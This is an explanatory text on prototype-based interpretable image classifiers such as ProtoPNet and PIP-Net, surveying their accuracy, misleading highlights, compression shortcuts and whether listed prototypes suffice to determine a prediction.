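Subtracting a prototype's average similarity from its maximum favours distinct parts of the bird over the background. A prototype of blue sky may match most of a picture, so its average is close to its maximum and little remains after the subtraction. A prototype of a striped wing matches only a small area, so more remains. In one example, the maximum was 6.10 and the average 0.52, which leaves 5.58.

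### Abstaining when nothing matches

In *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023), each number in a patch's list stands for one prototype, so prototypes are no longer stored as separate points. Softmax makes the numbers add up to 1. Ideally, one number is close to 1 and the patch belongs to that prototype alone. For example, a PIP-Net for chest X-rays in *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) divides each patch's total of 1 among 768 prototypes.

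Before the network learns any classes, it learns to assign patches consistently. Training alters each picture in two ways that leave it looking similar to a person, then compares the two results for each patch:

loss = −log(z′ · z″)

Here z′ and z″ are the patch's lists in the two versions, and z′ · z″ is found by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results. For example, if there are two prototypes and both versions give the list (0.9, 0.1), z′ · z″ is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the second version gives (0.1, 0.9) instead, z′ · z″ is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. A second term requires every prototype to appear in each batch of pictures. Without it, the network could reduce this loss to zero by assigning every patch to the same prototype.

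To score a class, PIP-Net takes each prototype's highest value in the image, multiplies it by the class's weight for that prototype and adds up the results. Unlike ProtoPNet, it rules out negative weights completely. It also sets most of the weights to zero, so each class depends on only a few prototypes.

PIP-Net uses softmax on the class scores only during training. Nauta and colleagues give the example of three low scores, 0.12, 0.65 and 0.21. Softmax would turn them into probabilities of 0.26, 0.45 and 0.29, even though nothing in the picture matches any class well. The original scores show how weak the matches are, so PIP-Net can abstain when all of them are close to zero, instead of giving a high probability to a class without a close match. But the scores aren't probabilities, so PIP-Net needs an additional step to output "cat (0.93)". It can also fail to abstain if a patch of an unfamiliar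 object activates a prototype that counts towards some class.

The pictures in a PIP-Net explanation are only illustrations of its prototypes. For each prototype, the system shows the ten training patches that activate it most strongly, according to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025). Showing several patches instead of one gives users a better chance of recognising the shared feature, but the paper reports that users often find the parts unclear.

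### Measuring angles instead of distances

Some later models, such as Deformable ProtoPNet, replace the distance between two lists of numbers, a and b, with the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The bars stand for the length of a list, meaning its distance from the origin of the latent space. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) are a distance of 5 apart, but their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum, because they point in the same direction. Cosine similarity can be useful if a patch in bright light produces larger numbers than the same patch in shade, but in similar proportions.

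Elhadri and colleagues call cosine similarity unreliable. One possible reason is that it depends on how the network scales its coordinates. The lists (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If the second coordinate becomes ten times as large, the lists become (1, 10) and (1, 0), and the similarity falls to 0.10. In an ordinary network, dividing the corresponding weights in the last layer by ten could keep the predictions the same even though the similarities changed. Distances have the same weakness. In a prototype network, the similarities affect the predictions, so training determines the scale. But training adjusts the scale to separate the classes, and the resulting similarities may not match what people consider similar.

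### Six prototypes for one wing

ProtoPNet's loss doesn't require the ten prototypes of a class to differ. The cluster cost is low as long as one of them closely matches part of the image. Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, show a case in which six of the ten represented nearly the same wing pattern. For the American goldfinch, five of the ten were on the background. Zhu, Fan and colleagues, in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, also find that prototypes usually represent redundant concepts.

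Redundant prototypes are a problem because their similarities add up. If six near-copies of a wing each have a similarity of 4 and a weight of 1, they add 24 to the class score. Naive Bayes similarly overcounts slit pupils when they are listed under two descriptions. Training can reduce the effect by adjusting the weights, but a user who sees ten matching parts may still think they are ten separate pieces of evidence.

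Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, attribute the redundancy to neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. A network can separate classes most clearly by giving all pictures of a class nearly the same position in latent space. If all patches from all goldfinch pictures end up close to one point, that point is also the best place for every goldfinch prototype. This is the limit that training approaches, but real networks don't fully reach it, since they can still learn separate prototypes for a head and a wing.

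AMP, a method by Jia and colleagues, requires the prototypes of a class to be perpendicular to each other in latent space, so no two can coincide. Perpendicular prototypes can still respond to the same area, for example one to a wing's colour and another to its pattern, so AMP also penalises overlap between the areas that activate them. It removes prototypes that a class doesn't need, and most bird pictures activate only three. Without the perpendicularity requirement, accuracy on the birds fell from 88.4% to 85.2%, so in this model redundancy made the predictions worse as well as the explanations. As in PIP-Net, the training patch in an explanation illustrates the prototype but is not identical to it.

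Lin and Wright instead divide the network's output into ten parts, called attention heads, which combine information from the patches in different ways. Each of a class's ten prototypes can match only one head. To measure the result, they use the body parts that people have marked in the bird photographs:

coverage = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of prototypes that overlap with at least one body part, and recall is the share of body parts that at least one prototype overlaps with. A second measure, diversity, falls when several prototypes cover the same pixels or when most of them are on a few body parts. The version with an added penalty for responding to the background had a coverage of 0.60 and a diversity of 0.43, compared with 0.44 and 0.15 for ProtoPNet. The most accurate version still allowed prototypes to respond to some background.

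A mammography model in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) takes each prototype from a different training image. The user therefore sees different images, but they could all show the same kind of tissue.

### The cost in accuracy

Chen and colleagues added their prototypes to six image networks of the time and compared each with an ordinary classifier built on the same network. The table shows how many birds each version identified correctly.

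| Image network | Ordinary classifier | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

Using prototypes raised accuracy for the two weakest networks and lowered it by 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points for the others. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to that of the best specialised classifiers of the time, but tripled the number of comparisons in the explanation. All these results are for pictures cropped to the bird. On full pictures, single ProtoPNets were between 72.7% and 75.7% accurate.

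Such differences in preparation make it hard to compare results between papers. ProtoTree got 82.2%, three points more than the ProtoPNet result it was compared with, but its image network was larger and had already been trained on plant and animal photographs. On car models, where ProtoTree didn't have that training, the difference was only half a point. Similarly, Lin and Wright report 81.7% for their model and 76.1% for ProtoPNet with DenseNet-161. Chen and colleagues had reported 80.1% for that combination on cropped pictures and 75.7% on full ones. The size of the improvement therefore depends on whether Lin and Wright cropped their pictures.

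Jia and colleagues' comparison avoids some of these problems because it tests many models on the same image networks. With a ResNet-50 that had already learned from plant and animal photographs, the results on the birds were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 85.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 84.0% |
| MGProto, the best earlier prototype model in the comparison | 86.6% |
| AMP | 88.4% |
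| PMG, a specialised classifier without prototypes | 89.2% |

A good prototype model can be more accurate than a plain classifier built on the same network, and come within a percentage point of a specialised one. This is better than people usually expect, because they assume that explanations reduce accuracy. However, PMG dates from 2020 and ResNet-50 from several years earlier, so the comparison doesn't show how prototype models would perform against the strongest classifiers of 2026. Birds and cars are also favourable cases, because their classes share the same parts and differ in the details of those parts. Elhadri and colleagues found little work on broader kinds of pictures, and they still list accuracy as one reason why prototype models are less popular than ordinary ones.

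### Prototypes in medicine

Doctors already compare new images with known cases, so medicine is an obvious field for prototypes. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, found 486 studies that used them in medical imaging, 401 of which appeared in 2024 or later. Many of these studies use prototypes for purposes other than explanation. For example, prototypes made by averaging a few labelled examples can help a network outline organs when labelled images are scarce.

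In Elhadri and colleagues' examples, a PIP-Net for ankle fractures learned sensible prototypes, which correspond to a standard classification of these fractures. Another, for skin lesions, learned a prototype for coloured patches that appeared only in pictures of benign lesions. This is the same kind of error as recognising wolves by the snow, but the prototype makes it visible, and developers can remove it. A more basic limitation of most prototype models is their low resolution. They typically work with pictures 224 pixels wide, while mammograms have millions of pixels and microscope slides can have billions, so shrinking an image may erase the signs a doctor would look for.

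Prototypes can also be added to an existing network without retraining it. In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) did this for pictures of the digestive tract. They divided each picture into 196 patches, grouped the patches of normal and abnormal pictures separately, and used the centre of each group as a prototype. Their system describes a patch's similarity to each prototype as low, medium or high and applies if-then rules to these descriptions. A picture counts as abnormal if at least half of its patches do.

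Vasilakakis and Iakovidis compared the rules with ordinary classifiers that used the same numbers from the same network. When the network was trained on images of the digestive tract, the rules came within a few points of the ordinary classifiers on AUC, the probability that a random abnormal image scores higher than a random normal one. On one collection, the AUC was about 0.99. The gap was larger when the network was trained on everyday photographs.

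However, each label applied to a whole picture, so training treated every patch of an abnormal picture as abnormal, even patches of healthy tissue. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis warn that the abnormal prototypes may therefore reflect the general appearance of abnormal pictures more than the lesions. A doctor could see a correct label and a close match with an "abnormal" prototype that shows no disease.

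Le and colleagues examined 101 of their studies in detail, choosing them mainly for new methods or less common tasks. Only 26 of these explain predictions with parts or cases, and only four of the 26 test whether the explanations are faithful.

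## Does the model match on what the reader sees?

Suppose a ProtoPNet explanation shows a cat's ear in the new photograph next to a cat's ear from a training photograph. The reader will probably assume that the network matched the ears, but this can be wrong in several ways:

- The patches may be close in latent space because of something a person would barely notice, such as the graininess of the picture.
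- The rectangle may be around the ear although the match depended on another part of the photograph.
- The patch may also contain fur, a collar and a bit of sofa, and the match may depend on any of them. Some patches contain no part of the animal at all.

In each of these cases, the reader misunderstands what the similarity score measures.

### Alike to the eye but not in latent space

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that people can understand ProtoPNet's explanations only if the model gives two patches a high similarity score exactly when they look alike to a person. They tested this on the bird photographs that Chen and colleagues used.

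Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved the training pictures of those species as heavily compressed JPEGs, which lose fine detail and gain faint marks that people hardly notice. They trained three ProtoPNets on the mixture of compressed and original pictures. They then compared the scores for compressed and original versions of the same test pictures, using only the species whose training pictures had been compressed.

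In the examples they show, the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply for the original version. The ranking of the prototypes also changed, so the explanation would have shown different ones. These are selected examples, but the accuracy results show that the effect was widespread:

| Image network | Test pictures compressed as in training | Original test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
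| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The pictures of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole drop came from the compressed species. If each half has about the same number of test pictures, accuracy on the compressed species fell by 63 to 72 percentage points. The networks relied heavily on the compression to recognise those species.

Compression played the same role as snow in the wolf photographs, but it is harder to notice. A reader might spot snow in a highlighted patch, but here the explanation showed one bird's head next to another, and nothing looked wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that this could happen whenever training pictures come from different sources, and they are most concerned about medicine. If most pictures of a disease came from one hospital's scanner, a prototype could respond to that scanner's noise while the doctor saw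 two similar patches of tissue.

They tried to fix this by compressing training pictures at random, regardless of species, so that compression no longer revealed the species. Accuracy was then 75–77% on compressed pictures and 76–78% on originals. The scores were much steadier, though they still varied slightly. But developers can only do this for differences they have thought of. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, note that PIP-Net could include compression among the alterations it already uses in training. They also describe an experiment in which cropping or rotating a picture made ProtoPNet find different prototypes, some from other classes, while ProtoTree kept the same ones.

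Patches that look different can also get a high score. Hoffmann and colleagues changed pictures too slightly for people to see, and ProtoPNet then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach while still predicting the correct species. Training the network to resist such changes reduced their success rate from more than 90% of pictures to about 30%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 20 points. Somebody has to craft these changes deliberately, so the compression result matters more for everyday use.

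### Changing one property at a time

Even if two patches do look alike, the reader may not know which property counts. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, give the example of a prototype from a white pelican, which could stand for the white neck, the orange beak or the beak's shape. To find out, they altered one property of a picture at a time. They shifted the hue, reduced the saturation or contrast, warped the shapes, or smoothed away the texture. Then they measured the effect on the prototype's score:

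importance in one picture = similarity before the change − similarity after it

To describe a prototype in general, they averaged this over all the training pictures, giving more weight to pictures that matched the prototype well:

overall importance = Σ (importance × similarity before) / Σ (similarity before)

Suppose a beak prototype has a similarity of 4 in one picture and 1 in another, where the beak is hidden. Changing the hue lowers the first score by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. The plain average of the two drops is 1, but the average weighted by similarity is (4 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 + 1) = 1.6. The second picture gets less weight because it provides little evidence about the prototype when the beak is hidden.

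Changing hue a lot and shape only a little would make hue seem more important than it is. Nauta and colleagues therefore adjusted the five alterations until each moved the pictures the same average distance in latent space.

They applied the method to all 2,000 prototypes of a ProtoPNet. Saturation and contrast had a moderate effect on most of them, while the importance of hue, shape and texture varied much more between prototypes. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked very similar, but for the same test picture one responded mostly to shape and contrast, two to hue and one to texture.

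Some prototypes were misleading. One showed red webbed feet, and a person might expect it to match other webbed feet, but its score depended on hue and hardly at all on shape. Another seemed to show a red eye, but it responded to dark and light stripes around the eye, so it also matched birds with black eyes. Labeling these prototypes as the features "webbed feet" and "red eye" would have been wrong.

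One limit of the method is that its alterations overlap, since smoothing the texture can also blur a shape. They also affect the whole picture, so a lower score may partly come from changes outside the patch. And a reader who learns that hue matters still doesn't know which colour the prototype responds to.

### More examples, or separate colours

Another remedy is to show several training patches for each prototype, as PIP-Net does. Elhadri and colleagues describe ProtoConcepts, which adds this to other prototype models. If the patches show red feet of many different shapes, the reader can work out that colour matters rather than shape. But if every patch comes from a species with red webbed feet, adding more patches doesn't help the reader tell which of the two matters.

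Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, designed a model that calculates colour separately. One network receives a greyscale version of the picture, so it can use shape and texture but not hue. A second network receives the picture shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels and processes each pixel on its own, so it can use colour but not shape. At each location, the model multiplies the two results, which are both between 0 and 1:

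similarity = shape-and-texture similarity × colour similarity

If a bird's head gets 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour, the product is 0.18. The explanation can show that the head has the right shape and texture for the species but the wrong colour. The class score is the average of the highest products for each part of the bird.

LucidPPN also uses a separate network to divide the bird into parts, so that corresponding prototypes of different species cover the same part, such as the head. A reader can then compare two species part by part. LucidPPN's accuracy is similar to that of other prototype models. On pictures of cars, Pach and colleagues found that colour was unimportant, which makes sense because most car models come in many colours.

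Shape and texture still share a single score in LucidPPN, so the reader can't tell which of them matched. A greyscale picture also keeps brightness, which the network for shape and texture could use to tell a white bird from a black one.

### Do people agree with the scores?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) asked people to rate how similar the matched patches looked. Each study had 50 participants recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. ProtoTree's scores had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.06). For ProtoPNet, two studies found rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52. The paper treats negative values as agreement here, but neither result was statistically significant.

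The ProtoPNet result is weak evidence of a disagreement. The reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are what these correlations would give with about ten data points, and a test that small can easily miss moderate agreement. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that people differ greatly when they rate a vague concept numerically, and that HIVE hid the model's activation values from participants.

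The ratings also depend on where the model drew its rectangles. If a rectangle was in the wrong place, participants compared the wrong parts of the pictures and may have given a low rating to a sensible match.

### When the rectangle is in the wrong place

ProtoPNet draws a rectangle by stretching its 7 × 7 grid of similarities over a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, smoothing the result and outlining the area with the highest values. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) argues that the smoothing makes the map look more detailed than it is, so non-experts may believe the model estimated every pixel's importance.

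The method also assumes that each cell depends on the pixels directly beneath it. But every layer of the network combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so after many layers a cell can depend on a much larger area, and sometimes on the whole picture.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much this matters. For each bird picture, they found the prototype with the highest activation and drew its rectangle. They then searched for small changes outside the rectangle that would lower the activation as much as possible:

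activation lost = average of (activation before − activation after) / activation before

This would be zero if the match depended only on what was inside the rectangle. They also measured how far the rectangle moved, as the share of the area covered by the old and new rectangles that only one of them covered. The table includes TesNet, a related model that projects patches onto prototypes instead of measuring distances. The "remedy" columns are for models that Sacha and colleagues trained to reduce the problem.

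| Model | Activation lost | With remedy | Rectangle moved | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 24.0% | 8.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 31.8% | 30.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 20.7% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 16.0% | 9.0% |

The changes also lowered ProtoTree's accuracy from 82.5% to 70.4%, although everything inside the rectangle stayed the same. These are worst cases, and an ordinary change of background would probably have a smaller effect. Still, the results show that a match can depend on parts of the picture that the explanation doesn't point the reader to. The size of the effect seems to depend on how large an area lies behind each cell. With VGG-16, an image network whose cells depend on smaller areas, ProtoPNet lost only 7.0% of its activation even without the remedy.

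Sacha and colleagues' remedy changes training in two ways. The network processes each picture twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted area hidden, and a penalty discourages differences between the two similarity maps. They also hide or distort random rectangles in the training pictures. Without the penalty, the rectangles reduced ProtoPNet's loss of activation to 5.0% on the birds but made no difference on pictures of cars.

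The penalty makes training about 40% longer. A strong penalty can also make the predictions less accurate, and in one version it lowered ProtoTree's accuracy on unaltered pictures to 72.4%. ProtoPool barely improved, and its rectangles moved the most, even though its focal similarity favours distinct parts of the picture.

Another option is to improve the highlight without changing the model. *This looks more like that* (2021) introduces Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which works backwards through the network from the similarity score to the pixels. At each layer, it distributes the score among the values that contributed to it.

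Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues compared PRP with the standard highlights by deleting the pixels each method ranked as most important (*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, 2023). If a highlight is accurate, deleting those pixels should destroy the match. They deleted up to 2% of each picture and averaged the results. For ProtoTree's prototypes, deleting the standard method's pixels left 98% of the similarity, so the method had mostly highlighted pixels that didn't matter. Deleting PRP's pixels left 77%.

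### Prototypes that seem to show only background

An inaccurate highlight can make a sensible prototype look like a mistake. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted the prototypes whose highlights almost entirely missed the bird:

| Model and image network | Standard highlight | PRP |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.0% | 1.3% |

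More than a third of ProtoTree's prototypes seemed to show branches, leaves or other background with the standard highlight, but only one did with PRP. The difference is smaller for ProtoPNet, partly because its pictures were cropped to the bird, so even a badly placed highlight was likely to touch the bird. But even with PRP, a tenth of the prototypes in the VGG-19 version missed the bird, so some prototypes probably do represent background.

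ProtoTree may still use the background despite the 0.5% figure. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a highlight as relevant if at least 5% of its pixels were on the bird, so the rest could be background. They also had to delete about 7% of the picture before the similarity fell below a fifth of its original value. A highlight that covers 2% of the picture therefore leaves out much of what the match depends on.

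The opposite mistake is also possible. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which ProtoPNet's imprecise highlights hid a model's reliance on an irrelevant mark, similar to a watermark, in the pictures of one class.

Even an accurate highlight may cover too many things. Elhadri and colleagues describe a ProtoPNet that distinguished cheaper neighbourhoods from more expensive ones. Its large patches contained several elements of the scene, so a reader couldn't tell which had raised or lowered the predicted price. The reader may then pick the element that fits their expectations.

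### Letting people correct the prototypes

People can remove prototypes that depend on the wrong thing. In ProtoPDebug, one of the systems in Elhadri and colleagues' survey, users inspect the prototypes and flag misleading ones. An extra term in the loss then discourages the network from learning them again. Another system, R3, trains a separate model on people's preferences and uses its ratings to reweight, replace and retrain prototypes.

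This works best if people can tell what a prototype responds to, and often they can't. With the standard highlights, a careful user might have removed a third of ProtoTree's prototypes for showing background, although nearly all of them depended at least partly on the bird. People may also reject a feature because it looks odd, even if it helps tell the classes apart. Elhadri and colleagues warn that this can reduce accuracy, and that users who give deliberately bad feedback can corrupt the model.

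Removing a background prototype doesn't guarantee that the background stops affecting the classification, either. Sacha and colleagues' experiment showed that a prototype with its rectangle on the bird can still depend on pixels elsewhere.

Some prototypes need splitting rather than removing because they respond to several unrelated things. The method in *Personalized Interpretability* links the patches that activate a prototype if they are similar enough, looks for groups in which every patch is linked to every other, and splits the prototype into any it finds. The groups depend on the similarity measure and the threshold, so the patches in a group may still not look alike to a reader.

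### Testing whether the problem is solved

Elhadri and colleagues found no agreement on how to judge the quality of prototype explanations. They report that researchers consider tests with experts on real tasks the best method but rarely run them because they are expensive. A vision-language model could describe what two patches share, but like any post hoc explanation, its description might not be the reason the prototype network matched them.

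Most tests therefore rely on automatic measures. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) lists scores for the consistency and stability of prototypes. Another measure, purity, is the share of a prototype's best-matching patches that show the same body part. Nauta and Seifert report a purity of up to 93% for PIP-Net on the birds. This is good evidence that each prototype keeps to one part of the bird, but it doesn't show whether the prototype responds to the part's colour or shape. Purity can also underrate useful prototypes. One that responds to yellow feathers anywhere on a bird would have low purity, although people would find it easy to understand.

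*Engram Memory Network* (2026) describes a prototype model and tests whether its matches go beyond the class label. The researchers trained the model with broad labels such as "tree", then checked whether it matched a pine to another pine rather than to an oak. It did much better than the models they compared it with, which suggests that it picks up details that aren't in the labels.

Asking people would have been the ideal way to measure visual similarity, but it wasn't feasible. The study instead used two automatic measures, LPIPS and DISTS, which are designed to reproduce human judgments of how alike two pictures look. By these measures, the model's prototypes resembled the new pictures more closely than other models' prototypes did. However, LPIPS and DISTS, like the model, calculate similarity from the internal values of a neural network, so they may miss some of the same differences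 that the model misses but a person would notice.

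## Are the listed features enough to settle the class?

Two pictures can have the same explanation and still get different predictions. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate this with a small imaginary ProtoPNet that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five prototypes, and it scores each class by multiplying each prototype's activation by its weight for that class and adding the results.

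| Prototype | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" | Activation, picture A | Activation, picture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Pictures A and B both score 115 for "royal", but A scores 47 for "emperor" and B scores 137. The strongest match in both pictures is the royal penguin's beak, with an activation of 8. If the system shows only the strongest match, its explanation for picture A is "royal penguin, because it has a royal penguin's beak". The same reason applies to picture B, where the royal penguin label would be wrong.

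So the royal penguin's beak isn't sufficient for the prediction "royal". A sufficient list has to meet this condition:

for every picture x: φ(x) ⇒ κ(x) = c

Here φ(x) means that x fits the list, κ(x) is the classifier's prediction for x, and c is the class it predicted for the original picture. Researchers call such a list an abductive explanation. They usually look for a minimal one, which stops being sufficient if any item is removed.

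A list of the strongest matches gives the activations of the listed prototypes and sets a ceiling for all the others, because no unlisted prototype can have a higher activation than the weakest listed one. Soria and colleagues use this ceiling in a simple algorithm that starts with the strongest match and adds the next strongest until no rival class can win. After each addition, it calculates the worst case for the predicted class by assigning the ceiling to unlisted prototypes that favour the rival and 0 to those that favour the predicted class.

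For picture A, the algorithm starts with the royal beak, so the other four activations can be anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case, the crest has 0 and the other three have 8, which gives "emperor" 216 and "royal" 120, so the list isn't sufficient yet. The algorithm then adds the next strongest match, the emperor's neck patch, with 3, so the remaining three activations can be at most 3. The worst case is now 81 for "emperor" and 95 for "royal", and the algorithm stops because "royal" wins even then.

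The sufficient explanation for "royal penguin" therefore lists a royal penguin's beak and an emperor penguin's neck patch. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong class, but it is listed because its low activation rules out strong matches with the remaining prototypes. A reader who took every item as a reason for the prediction would misunderstand the list.

The guarantee also applies only to pictures with exactly these two activations. But with the neck patch still at 3, "emperor" could not win as long as the beak's activation stayed above 6.6.

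### How long the list has to be

Soria and colleagues ran the algorithm on ProtoPNets trained on seven collections of pictures, starting with ten prototypes per class. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs of everyday things, in 10 and 100 classes. The last three columns show the average number of prototypes in a sufficient list.

| Pictures | Prototypes at the start | All predictions | Correct ones | Wrong ones |
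|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Cats and dogs, by breed | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Nobody would read a list of 239 bird parts. Soria and colleagues argue that the list's length reveals something about prototype networks, which people often describe as interpretable by design. They don't see the length as a flaw in their method.

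In every collection with wrong predictions, those predictions needed longer lists than correct ones. A likely reason is that the winning class has a smaller lead when the classifier is wrong, so the ceiling has to drop further before it rules out the other classes. Soria and colleagues suggest using list length as a sign of uncertainty. This looks most promising for cars, where wrong predictions needed more than eleven times as many prototypes as correct ones, compared with only 1.6 times as many for birds.

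The length also depends on the network's design. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) applied the same algorithm to five kinds of prototype network trained on the birds. In the Gaussian version of ProtoPNet, each prototype has its own spread in latent space as well as a position.

| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in a sufficient list (average ± spread) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 ± 218 |
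| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 ± 211 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 ± 44 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 ± 156 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 ± 38 |

PIP-Net probably does well because most of its prototypes have activations near 0 in any one picture, so the ceiling drops quickly. A second algorithm relies on most of PIP-Net's weights being zero. It lists every prototype with a nonzero weight for the predicted class, which determines that class's score exactly, and then bounds the other classes' scores, since no PIP-Net activation can exceed 1. This shortened the average list from 131 prototypes to 30 for cat and dog breeds, but made it much longer for birds, at more than a quarter of all the prototypes.

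The most accurate network in the table, TesNet, has the second-shortest lists, so short lists don't seem to require giving up accuracy. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because ProtoPool's 67 prototypes are about 30% of its total, while TesNet's 58 are about 3%. Developers often remove or merge redundant prototypes after training, which would shorten the lists, but Soria and colleagues tested the networks without this step.

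### Do nearly all ordinary explanations mislead?

An ordinary ProtoPNet explanation shows about ten prototypes. In the 2025 experiments, a list sufficient to settle the class contained more than ten prototypes on average for every dataset except the digits. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original explanations for these models are misleading.

The averages alone don't show whether ten prototypes are enough for most pictures. The average for correctly classified cars was 12.3 prototypes, but it would also be 12.3 if nine pictures in ten needed five prototypes and the tenth needed 78. In that case, ten prototypes would be enough for 90% of the pictures.

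The conclusion follows for CIFAR-100. No list can have more than 1,000 prototypes and the average is 896.6, so at least about 90% of the lists must have more than ten. For the birds, the same calculation shows only that at least 12% do. The 2026 results give a better estimate because they include the spread. If 218 is the standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality, which limits how many values can lie far below an average, implies that at least 66% of ProtoPNet's lists for birds had more than ten prototypes. The true share may well be higher. For PIP-Net, the spread is twice the average. Since no list can have fewer than one prototype, a few very long lists must raise the average, and many of the others may have fewer than ten.

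Another reason for doubt is that the algorithm's worst cases may be impossible. In the penguin example, it considers a bird whose beak matches a royal penguin's and an emperor penguin's equally well. If the two prototypes are far apart in latent space, no patch can be close to both. The triangle inequality makes this precise. For a patch z and prototypes p and q, with d for distance:

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

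If a patch is 0.2 from the royal beak and the two beaks are 1.5 apart, the patch must be between 1.3 and 1.7 from the emperor's beak. With ProtoPNet's formula, the patch's similarity to the emperor's beak is therefore at most 0.47. The simpler algorithm would allow any value up to 3.26, which is the patch's similarity to the royal beak.

On CIFAR-10, adding this rule reduced the average list from 41.4 items to 8.7. The network in that test had only one patch per picture. The bird network has 49, and a limit on one patch doesn't apply to the others, so the list has to specify pairs of a patch and a prototype. The list needed 671 pairs on average for correct bird predictions and all 98,000 for wrong ones.

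Even a pattern that is geometrically possible may not come from any real photograph. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, describe the problem with a classifier that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. A set of pixels might be enough to settle the answer for every real 0 and 1, but fail when someone fills in the other pixels with part of a cat. They therefore add a condition to the definition:

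for every input x that fits the list: if x is realistic, the prediction for x is c

A second classifier has to decide what is realistic, which is often harder than the original task. For some simple models, such as decision trees, a computer can quickly find a minimal sufficient list, but the realism condition makes the problem NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) adds that ignoring the links between features also produces redundant explanations. For example, if a decision holds for all women, a separate explanation for pregnant women is redundant.

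The reported lengths are therefore upper limits, and lists that only had to cover real photographs could be shorter. Picture B in the penguin example is just a set of numbers, so two real photographs with the same ten matches and different predictions would be a stronger demonstration. An insufficient list misleads only people who take it to be sufficient, not someone who reads "it has a royal penguin's beak" as one reason among several.

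### Removing features instead of adding them

A sufficient set of named features can be very short. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use CLIP to find a direction in latent space for each named feature, such as "harbour", and erase a feature by removing that direction from the numbers the network has computed for a picture. A set of features is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when they erase all the others. "Harbour" alone was sufficient for some pictures of ships, and "forest" alone was sufficient for some pictures of deer. A few short sets like these covered most of the pictures.

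These lists are shorter mainly because the test is easier. Canizales and colleagues only take features away, while Soria and colleagues also allow a rival's features to become stronger. In penguin picture A, the royal beak alone passes the easier test. With everything else erased, "royal" has 80 and "emperor" has 0. Putting back any of the other activations gives "emperor" at most 47, so "royal" still wins. But picture B shows that the same beak isn't sufficient when the emperor's features can become stronger.

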